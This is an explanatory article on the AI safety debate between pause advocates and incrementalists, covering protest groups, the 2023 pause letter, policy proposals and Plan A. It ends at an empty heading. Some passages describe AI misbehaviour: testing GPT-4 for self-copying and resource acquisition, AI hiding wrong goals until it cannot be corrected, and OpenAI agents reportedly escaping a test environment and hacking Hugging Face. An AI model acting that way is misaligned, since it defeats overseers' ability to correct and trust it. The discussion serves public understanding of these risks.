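# Pause Advocates and Incrementalists in AI Safety: How the Two Camps Argue, Clash and Cooperate

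## Who are the pause advocates and the incrementalists?

Pause advocates and incrementalists are two camps within AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People in both camps think that AI could kill nearly everyone, or leave humanity alive but no longer in control of its future. Pause advocates campaign publicly for a halt to the development of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems, built by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Incrementalists work for limited laws, standards and better practices inside those companies. Incrementalists who deal directly with governments or companies are often called insiders.

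Engineers train modern AI systems on enormous amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, and nobody has a dependable way to check that a system will keep doing what its makers intended once it becomes more capable than they are. The fear is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to resist correction, and then there may be no second chance to fix it. Many in the field worry especially about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and train their successors with little or no human involvement, because it would leave people less time to notice a mistake.

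Some of the people who build these systems share the worry. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Barten and Meindertsma, two campaigners for a pause, soon cited it as a sign that the danger was widely recognized. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI development leading to disastrous outcomes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. When Anthropic prepared to list its shares in November 2026, it warned investors of concerns, some from inside the company, about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Protesters reprinted the passage on Ban RSI's *Their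 IPO. Our lives*, the web page for a rally outside Anthropic's offices.

People's estimates of the risk are therefore a poor guide to which camp they belong to. Someone can think extinction quite likely and still work full-time on a transparency bill because they believe the bill is achievable and a halt is not. Someone else may put the odds at one in twenty and want a halt because they consider that an appalling risk to impose on everyone.

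### What they ask for

A pause is a halt to training more capable frontier AI, usually until developers can show that it is safe. Companies could pause voluntarily, or governments could enforce a pause by law or treaty. PauseAI, the best-known protest network, wants a pause enforced by treaty. PauseAI (2024) proposed that an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, approve large training runs. The agency would forbid training general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, unless developers could guarantee their safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its developers expected it to outperform GPT-4. Inspectors would look for secret runs by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and encouraging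 whistleblowers.

Developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so that text would have ruled out most of what the companies now sell if governments had adopted it. By 2026 PauseAI had loosened the wording. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of its members, da Rui and Fournes, describe the demand as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development", eventually secured by a binding treaty.

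A conditional pause takes effect only if some stated trigger occurs. Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco protest group, asks the head of every major lab to promise publicly and voluntarily to stop developing frontier models if every other major lab credibly does the same. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) took this demand from the group's website. The writer Robin Sloan joined the group's march in July 2026 because of this demand. Sloan wrote that a march against AI in general would not have drawn him, but this one had an objective that somebody could meet.

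The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that Otto Barten directs, prefers a different trigger for a pause. Its *New AI safety treaty paper out!* proposes a treaty under which development stops once AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, judge the risks unacceptable. That pause would begin too late if the institutes missed something, while Stop the AI Race's would never begin if one big lab refused.

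A permanent ban has no planned end, but it can be combined with a pause. On 3 September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders called for both an immediate pause on advanced AI development and "a permanent BAN on superintelligence", as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. According to a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, his bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and would stop other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules.

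The ban's definition of superintelligence is a problem because, read literally, it might already cover products on the market. Sanders and Casar include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, while the term usually means a system that far exceeds human performance. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders made his call. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas.

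Some other proposed bans could be lifted. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in the encyclopaedia entry *Superintelligence ban*. This is closer to a pause with demanding conditions for ending it. Stop AI, the most radical of the protest groups, wants governments to destroy existing general-purpose models and permanently forbid new ones, arguing that no experiment could ever prove that such a system will stay safe.

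Modest legislation lets AI development continue but puts duties on developers. In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act. It would give the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year, require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices, and make them hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether those practices are adequate. In exchange, states could not pass their own laws on model development for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an issue of an AI policy newsletter, called it the most serious AI safety bill so far and described a safety community divided over whether the trade was worth it. The draft did not force companies to follow the auditors' advice, though a Trahan aide told Transformer that the final version would. Auditors with that power could in principle tell a company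 to stop, which would bring even this bill close to a conditional pause.

Engagement with companies relies on persuasion and help rather than law. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The team tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources on its own, and concluded that it was not effective at doing so. The team later became METR, an independent organisation that measures what frontier models can do. Such work produces knowledge that outsiders could not otherwise get, but it depends on the company's consent at every step.

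### Quiet work, and what ended it

Until 2023, insiders did nearly all of this work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, spent most of its history on the theory of how to make a powerful AI safe. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT with Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, an interview with Shapira, PauseAI US leader Holly Elmore accused Yudkowsky of having wanted his own team to build a powerful AI and use it for one decisive act, without asking anyone's consent. Shapira thought Yudkowsky would probably have brought in more people as the work advanced, but in neither account did early MIRI plan to rely on mass public support.

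Others went to work at the labs as safety researchers, or took jobs in government and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game" and quotes Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, as saying that most advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the group's report, has heard some specialists dismiss public involvement and others oppose it for fear that AI safety will become a partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States. She finds the fear of partisanship more reasonable.

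Transformer credits the inside game with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute, the testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024, and the computing power that labs set aside for safety research. The government measures all came to fruition after ChatGPT had drawn wide public attention to AI, so they are poor evidence of what quiet work could have achieved without that attention. They also proved fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act.

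OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within weeks, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of anything stronger for at least six months. PauseAI took its central idea from that letter. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

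The people who now began to campaign had feared AI before these products appeared. Meindertsma had worried since reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Guido Reichstadter, who later co-founded Stop AI, told Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, that the danger first occurred to him in college and that ChatGPT made it concrete. These are two men's recollections, but they fit the timing. A chatbot that anyone could try made it possible to discuss the subject with strangers, and the rapid releases made gradual persuasion look too slow.

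Campaigners also came to think that good arguments alone would not move politicians. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who is convinced by an excellent briefing but does nothing because no voter has ever written to her about it. They report a similar case from PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them and asked for more public support. One sympathetic politician does not establish a general rule, but the money on the other side gives their argument some support. In August 2025, a network of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to the AI industry.

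### The organisations

Eight groups make up most of the organised call for a halt. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes four of them (Stop AI, PauseAI, PauseAI US and ControlAI) and how their methods differ.

| Group | Beginnings | Demand | Methods and attitude to lawbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Utrecht, May 2023; Joep Meindertsma | Pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty | Protests, national chapters, pressure on politicians; bars illegal acts |
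| PauseAI US | First US protest in 2023; Holly Elmore | Treaty to pause frontier AI until it is safe | Rallies, meetings with Congress; commits itself to nonviolence and the law |
| Stop AI | 2024; Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter | Permanent ban on AI at or above GPT-4's level | Civil disobedience: members block office doors and risk arrest |
| Stop the AI Race | Marches from March 2026; Michaël Trazzi | Each lab promises to pause if all the others do | Marches; urges lab employees to quit |
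| Ban RSI | Rally in November 2026 | No AI stronger than today's may do AI research | Rally outside Anthropic |
| ControlAI | 2023; offshoot of the start-up Conjecture | Laws to prevent superintelligence | Briefs lawmakers, buys advertising; holds no demonstrations |
| MIRI | 2000; Eliezer Yudkowsky | International agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence | Research, draft treaty text, briefings |
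| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Prohibition on superintelligence until science and the public are satisfied | Open letters, policy research, grants |

PauseAI lists PauseAI US among its national organisations, with Elmore as executive director, but da Rui and Fournes describe the American group as a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach. Stop AI's founders started it because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law.

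PauseAI US demands a treaty, but it tells donors that most of its good effects will probably come from shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians and the public consider fit to discuss. It expects that shift to make "more moderate AI Safety measures" possible. If it is right, the pause campaign helps incrementalists even if no pause ever happens.

The pause advocacy groups are small. Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI has had under $600,000 in total resources since 2023, spread over more than 15 countries, and that its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people. PauseAI US brought close to 100 people to the Capitol in April 2026, according to *A future worth fighting for* by its organising director, De Simone. Stop the AI Race drew nearly 200 marchers in San Francisco in March 2026 and about 400 in July. Dozens attended its 17 September protest, where it also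 called for a global treaty and asked the city to declare an AI emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

Ban RSI asks for the least of the eight. Its organisers would let today's models continue the research they already do, but ban stronger models from taking part. They concede that this would only keep progress from speeding up, not slow it down, and they would prefer a full coordinated pause. They chose the narrower demand because they think it is simple enough for companies to agree on. *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (Raemon, 2026) interprets the request as one for a government ban, a voluntary stop by the labs, or both. The Future of Life Institute's statement *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), issued the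 day before the rally, had the same target.

Incrementalist organisations draft legislation, lobby and test AI systems. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored a California bill with Encode, which Sneha Revanur started in 2020 as a youth group. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care against catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, supported by Encode and the Secure AI Project, a small policy group. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies in Washington. METR is less involved in politics and focuses on testing AI systems.

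Not everyone on this side thinks that such measures are enough. In November 2026, *AISN #85*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, treated it as an open question whether to convince developers to stop advancing capabilities or to keep the most responsible ones ahead. The Center's writers doubted that restrictions on data centres would prevent a catastrophe, since builders would move elsewhere and algorithms can improve without new data centres. They thought prevention might require rules on the development process itself.

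### Groups that fit neither camp neatly

ControlAI wants superintelligence never to be built without humanity in control, and on that demand it belongs with the pause advocates, but in its daily work it acts as an insider. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against superintelligence, then informing everyone relevant in the democratic process. According to its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year. MIRI now works in a similar way. Its governance researchers, including Abecassis, have drafted an example agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research.

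Da Rui and Fournes address this by borrowing from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought that a lasting movement needs citizens, organisers, reformers and rebels. They count ControlAI and MIRI as reformers and PauseAI as the organiser. Their essay is also an appeal for funds, and this classification leaves PauseAI alone in a niche that donors have neglected. The scheme still explains how a politician can receive nearly the same request from a professional in a meeting room and from a crowd outside.

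The Alliance for Secure AI moved from an incrementalist position toward a pause within half a year. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager, started it in Washington in 2025 as a bipartisan group, and in June 2026 it was asking Congress for a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. In November it joined Public Citizen and two other nonprofits in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company, to block their development of AI models. Such a court order would amount to a pause without a treaty or a new statute.

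In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged Washington to back an international framework capable of slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI. Although the signatories are industry insiders, they want governments to be able to slow AI development, which is most of what a pause treaty would contain. They have not asked for a slowdown now.

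## What did the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause achieve?

In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted all key developers to take part and outsiders to be able to verify the pause. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

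During the pause, labs and independent experts would agree on shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter also listed measures that do not require a pause, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. An incrementalist could support all of these. The letter's appeal to both camps helps explain why so many different people signed it and why few of them liked all of it.

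The institute did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter. Days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it suggested measuring power by the amount of computation in a training run, a measure that PauseAI later used too. Because the limit was set at the level of the leading model, OpenAI would have had to stop, while rivals with weaker models could have kept training until they matched GPT-4.

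The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting AI scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both signed. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. The letter leaked onto social media before its launch on 29 March, and some people maliciously added the names of others who had never agreed to sign. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures in its early coverage, and by September there were more than 30,000, according to The Guardian (2023). The institute's counter showed 31,810 in August 2026, so nearly all of the signatures came in the first six months.

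*Why They're Worried*, by the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023), put the number of signatures at over 50,000 in the spring of 2023. The institute's later counts do not support that figure, which may have included unverified names. The paper's interviews are more useful. The students emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 replies and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". The interviewees signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted companies, regulators or the public to notice. The study was coursework without peer review, and the people who replied may differ from those who did not, but it is a good reason not to count all 30,000 signatures as support for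 a pause.

### Reception

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) covered the launch. In April, Sam Altman complained that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If that was true, six months without training would have disrupted OpenAI very little, and so achieved very little. Bill Gates did not think that asking one group to pause would solve anything, and the investor Reid Hoffman dismissed the letter as virtue signalling. Some AI executives did sign, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which made image generators. Musk, who also signed, soon started his own AI company, xAI.

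Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers, were angrier. Timnit Gebru and others accused the institute of sensationalism and of promoting a science-fiction future over the problems AI was already causing. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), virtually all critics of the 2023 public warnings about AI complained that they neglected current harms. The letter's first footnote had cited a paper by Gebru and her colleagues as evidence that AI poses serious risks. The institute replied that the two sets of concerns were compatible and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for limits on autonomous weapons.

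The charge that the letter neglected present harms is partly unfair, since propaganda and job losses come first among the dangers it lists. But the critics were right that a pause would not address those harms. The systems causing them were already on the market, and the Future of Life Institute had said explicitly that a pause would not affect such systems.

Some sceptics doubted that machines were anywhere near human ability and thought the letter advertised the products it warned about. A commenter under *Debate series*, the announcement of a later online debate about a pause, called the petition a "stunt" and the danger low to non-existent. The institute conceded that it might be wrong about how soon general AI would arrive, but argued that the systems were growing more powerful whatever people called them. It gave the example of a drug-discovery model that researchers had used to generate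 designs for biochemical weapons. Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising language models, signed the letter despite his doubts about the technology.

People who worked on catastrophic risk were also divided. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) signed and went on BBC radio to explain why, according to CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Few employees of the leading labs signed. Many safety specialists shared the fear behind the letter but thought six months was too short, the timing was wrong, or nobody could enforce a pause. This group's best-known complaint was that the institute had asked for far too little.

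### Yudkowsky's reply

On the day of the launch, TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Yudkowsky (2023) said that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he had refused to sign because the letter understated the danger. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built an AI much smarter than people under current conditions. He argued that researchers could not calculate in advance when a system would cross that line, and might not notice when it did. Getting from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. That work would have to succeed on the first critical attempt, because nobody would survive a fatal mistake to learn from it.

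Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power used to train any system. They would lower the cap over the years as better methods reduced the computing power developers needed. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He accepted that enforcement might carry some risk of nuclear war.

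Much of the argument that followed was about the airstrikes. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, and its members have funded and staffed much of AI safety. On their discussion site, the EA Forum, some readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* defended Yudkowsky for stating openly what treating AI like nuclear weapons would involve. One pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another answered that both cases were weak evidence about bombing China, because a nuclear power had attacked a non-nuclear one. A reader who put the chance of disaster below 20% called the plan "absolutely insane". Someone else feared that it would make safety advocates lose credibility with people who wanted to use AI to improve the world.

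Yudkowsky's demand has held up better among campaigners than the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month voluntary pause. PauseAI went on to propose an international body that tracks chips and limits training, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky described.

### A statement that the companies would sign

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on extinction, published on 30 May 2023, ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. This time the companies' leaders signed. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with executives from Microsoft and Google, but nobody from Meta's leadership. Bengio, who had signed the March letter, also signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the technology behind today's systems.

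The Center kept the text short on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told The New York Times (*AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*) that a long menu of interventions would have diluted the message. People who disagreed about what the danger was or how to prevent it could still agree that it existed. The statement was also easy to sign because it contained no deadline, threshold or instruction to anyone in particular. A chief executive could sign it and still approve a new training run without breaking his word.

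The March letter shows the difference. It quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The institute agreed and added, "That point is now." OpenAI had accepted the principle, but the two disagreed about when to act on it.

Some critics thought the companies signed out of self-interest. According to *Measuring the Machine*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference". A headline in the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that it was a marketing ploy. The statement probably helped the companies look responsible, but most of the signatories had no model to sell, so marketing cannot explain why everyone signed.

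The statement made the fear of extinction harder to dismiss as a fringe belief. When a reporter asked about Yudkowsky's article at a White House briefing in the spring, one reader on the EA Forum compared the exchange to a scene from the disaster satire *Don't Look Up*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence* that nobody laughed when the question came up again after the statement. But agreeing about the danger did not commit the companies to anything. In September, as the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's Anthony Aguirre complained in the *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) that the companies admitted the risks but would not say when or how they would slow down.

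### The AI Pause Debate Week

That same month the EA Forum hosted the first structured argument between the camps. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism invited eleven people to write about whether advocates should push for a pause. Three posts appeared on 16 September and another followed each day. The writers included a MIRI researcher, an anonymous employee of a major AI lab and Holly Elmore, who was already campaigning for a pause.

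*Pause For Thought*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, summed up the debate over the pause. Nearly all the participants thought that AI was dangerous, but none would defend the six-month pause. Many had signed the letter, yet Alexander called it a compromise so watered down that nobody really supported it. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would also keep improving during a pause. When it ended, companies could use the better hardware to make one large jump instead of several small ones, leaving less chance to catch problems along the way. Safety researchers call this a compute overhang. The most careful companies were also the most likely to obey, so a poorly enforced pause would hand their lead to less careful ones.

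The participants suggested several replacements. Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended a total stop lasting decades, for much the same reasons as Yudkowsky. David Manheim and Thomas Larsen wanted regulators with the power to inspect and block dangerous models, and Manheim would have paused development until such an agency existed. Others would halt development just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most capable models to study. The halt would last as long as the leading developers' head start allowed. But nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous.

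Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, argued against any pause. She expected illegal labs to train models remotely on hardware in countries that had not joined, and the least careful researchers to move to employers there. She also expected safety researchers to lose access to new systems. She considered that access essential because, in her view, their theoretical work before large language models had mostly led nowhere. She quoted Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes as a sign of where enforcement could lead. Bensinger's side could answer that her case depends on her belief that alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what people intend, was going fairly well. Several commenters replied that a model that behaves well under supervision might still be hiding other goals.

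The anonymous lab employee argued for a conditional pause. Regulators would require a developer to stop when its model reached a set level in standard tests, for example when it could do 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80% reliability. Development would resume once the developer had shown that the danger was under control. This would let researchers work with stronger models before the halt, and it would attract broader support, because most people accept that nobody should build a system that looks very dangerous. The plan relies on tests that catch the danger in time. The employee thought a low enough trigger could make the chance of missing it tiny.

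The same writer opposed using public pressure to get a pause. The writer thought public pressure would get more done, which was a huge advantage, but expected a crowd to demand an unconditional halt because a conditional one is too complicated for a short slogan. Companies would then focus on safety work that looked good to outsiders, while the best research is technical and hard to explain. As an example, the writer imagined the public turning against a common method of training chatbots on human feedback. Governments would regulate it heavily, and the labs might switch to recursive self-improvement, which the writer considered much worse. The writer preferred to persuade labs and policymakers directly and thought this was already working.

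Elmore, who had just led a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office, argued that the movement was neglecting its most natural ally, the public. She said most people in Western countries disliked AI and wanted to stop it, and that in a democracy their support was worth more than good relations with a few companies. She also thought "Pause AI" was a simple demand that would be hard to misinterpret harmfully, which the lab employee flatly denied.

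Alexander was disappointed with the debate because most participants posted a manifesto and left. But it did clear up some confusion. Manheim concluded that many opponents had been arguing against policies that supporters were not proposing, because people used "pause" to mean such different things.

### What changed afterwards

No company paused, and no government imposed the moratorium. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up and were spending vast sums on infrastructure to train larger models. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe talking about one. Organisers have an obvious reason to say this after a failure, but the early signatories Struckman and Kupiec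 interviewed said something similar within weeks of the launch.

The letter may have slowed some companies a little. One signatory, the psychiatry professor Peter Reiner, thought it had given them cover to be cautious, but he admitted that nobody could know. Another, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, explained that a full stop was unlikely because no company trusted the others to stop too. The institute had asked them all to act together but had given them no way to rely on each other. Stop the AI Race later tried to avoid this problem by asking for conditional promises instead.

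The letter's clearest effect was the founding of PauseAI within two months. The success of ChatGPT would probably have produced some protest movement anyway, but PauseAI took its demand for a pause from the letter.

The political effects are harder to trace. According to the institute's FAQs, UNESCO used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on its global ethics principles. That is a direct link, but UNESCO cannot compel anyone to act. Tegmark credits the letter with Senate hearings and making politicians comfortable asking about the subject. The timing fits, but ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the extinction statement were also drawing attention to AI in the same months, and no evidence separates their effects from the letter's.

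The case that the letter led to government action is weaker still. On the first anniversary, Aguirre listed President Biden's executive order, the international safety summit at Bletchley Park and the EU's AI Act among the year's progress, but he did not say that the letter had caused them. The letter cannot have started the AI Act, which the institute was already supporting when it published the letter. Both camps can also claim the British government's AI taskforce of 2023. The anonymous lab employee cited it as proof that quiet work with policymakers succeeds, but its chair, Ian Hogarth, had signed the letter.

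When the six months were up, the Future of Life Institute itself changed its demands. It called for developers to register large computing clusters, submit to audits and obtain licences before deploying powerful systems, all measures an incrementalist could have proposed. Two years later it again called for a halt, this time with no end date, in the statement on superintelligence that had gathered 134,015 signatures by August 2026.

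## What do the two camps actually disagree about?

Manheim complained that people in the 2023 debate were attacking pauses nobody had proposed. That is less true now that both sides have written detailed plans. The most discussed is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it would delay superintelligence to 2040. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who took part in the 2023 debate.

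Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that might follow once AI systems automate AI research. Companies would publish their research methods and keep improving their models until the models matched the best human experts. Then everyone would hold at that level for some years. The authors compare this with Plan S, a complete shutdown, which they sympathise with but do not recommend. Plan A combines a treaty, a halt at a set level of capability and a list of modest laws to start with, so people from both camps have found parts of it to dispute.

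### The difficulty of alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted extinction in 2023. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that it would happen because a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would end up with goals nobody intended. The best support for this view is that the worst failures may not show up in testing. Kokotajlo, who is less pessimistic, explained why in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. An AI that understands its situation and has the wrong goals has a reason to hide them until nobody can correct it. Developers may also change the basic design of their systems several times before superintelligence, and each change could break safety methods that worked before.

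Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that alignment was going fairly well. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok made a similar case in 2026, in comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Tabarrok asked what anyone could have worked out about making Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, safe if AI development had paused in 2023. He thought that alignment had improved along with capability and would keep improving, because customers want systems they can control. Customer demand is a good reason to expect companies to fix the failures their customers see, but a weaker reason to expect them to find hidden ones.

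Kokotajlo thinks a decade of purely human research would probably not solve alignment. But he thinks a few years might be enough if researchers first built honest AIs at the level of human experts and ran a billion of them at 100 times human speed. Soares particularly doubts the step of using AIs for alignment research. He expects people who do this to settle on wrong answers and to push ahead when they should back off.

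In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo considers this a real loss of control. An optimist can reply that people noticed, and that OpenAI can learn from it. A more informative test would be for one team to train a model to pursue a hidden goal and for another team, not knowing the goal, to try to find it. As models became more capable, a fair reader should move towards Belrose's view if the second team kept succeeding, and Soares would look more likely to be right if it began to fail.

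### The value of modest steps

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's published promise to add safeguards or stop when its models reach stated danger levels. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote in October 2023 that a very good RSP might cut the risk about tenfold. He added that a lasting, well-enforced global pause would cut it further if the world were united behind one. He promoted company policies because the world was not united.

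Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, put rough numbers on this way of thinking in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt estimated a 7% risk of AI takeover if strong international cooperation allowed ten years of careful work, and 75% if almost nobody made a dedicated effort. Between these extremes, the US government might secure one to three years for safety work, or a leading company might use a lead of a few months for it. In a worse case, a small team inside a company would have to work with limited computing power. Greenblatt thought safety specialists should mostly prepare for the cases that depend on companies. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, made a similar argument in early 2025 about what a safety staff of only about ten could do at a careless company.

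Other incrementalists put more faith in law. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht proposes starting with transparency rules, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then building a supervised market for independent auditors, and finally passing narrow laws to fix the problems the auditors find. He does not think anyone knows enough about future AI to justify something more drastic.

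If Soares is right about alignment, this sequence would do little to prevent disaster, though the public would see it more clearly. Mowshowitz, who has not endorsed Plan A either, wrote that "all known light touch solutions do not help much". Kokotajlo has suggested a modest rule that might do more. He thinks frontier companies use perhaps half their computing power for research and training. A law could require them to use 80% for serving customers and only 20% for research, and inspectors could check this without knowing much about the work. He guessed, off the top of his head, that this would slow progress by 25% or 50%.

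These are all guesses about laws and policies that mostly do not exist yet. A fair reader could learn a lot from a case in which a modest rule made a company give something up, such as an auditor's objection that held back a profitable model. Published safety plans that changed no decisions would be evidence for Soares and Mowshowitz's view.

### How soon dangerous systems arrive

Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. He bases this partly on the growth in AI companies' revenue and on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can finish on its own, which has grown exponentially for years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he did not know where to start criticising it. The technology writer Ramez Naam expects returns in AI to diminish so steeply that better software alone could not cause an intelligence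 explosion.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks most of the argument over Plan A is about whether AI is a normal technology or superintelligence is coming soon. He isn't sure which is true, but he would side with the plan's critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to its supporters if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

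Views on AI timelines separate pause advocates and incrementalists from the sceptics more clearly than from each other. Short timelines make a halt more urgent, but they also leave less time to negotiate one, which is a reason to join a company's safety team instead. Da Rui and Fournes claim that PauseAI could organise enough voters in time under a wide range of timelines, but they have not yet shown it.

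METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models well, so the trend that persuaded many people is hard to extend. The pace of AI research is now a better indicator. If AI systems did most of the work inside the labs and models still improved no faster than before, that would support Naam's position.

### Verifying a treaty

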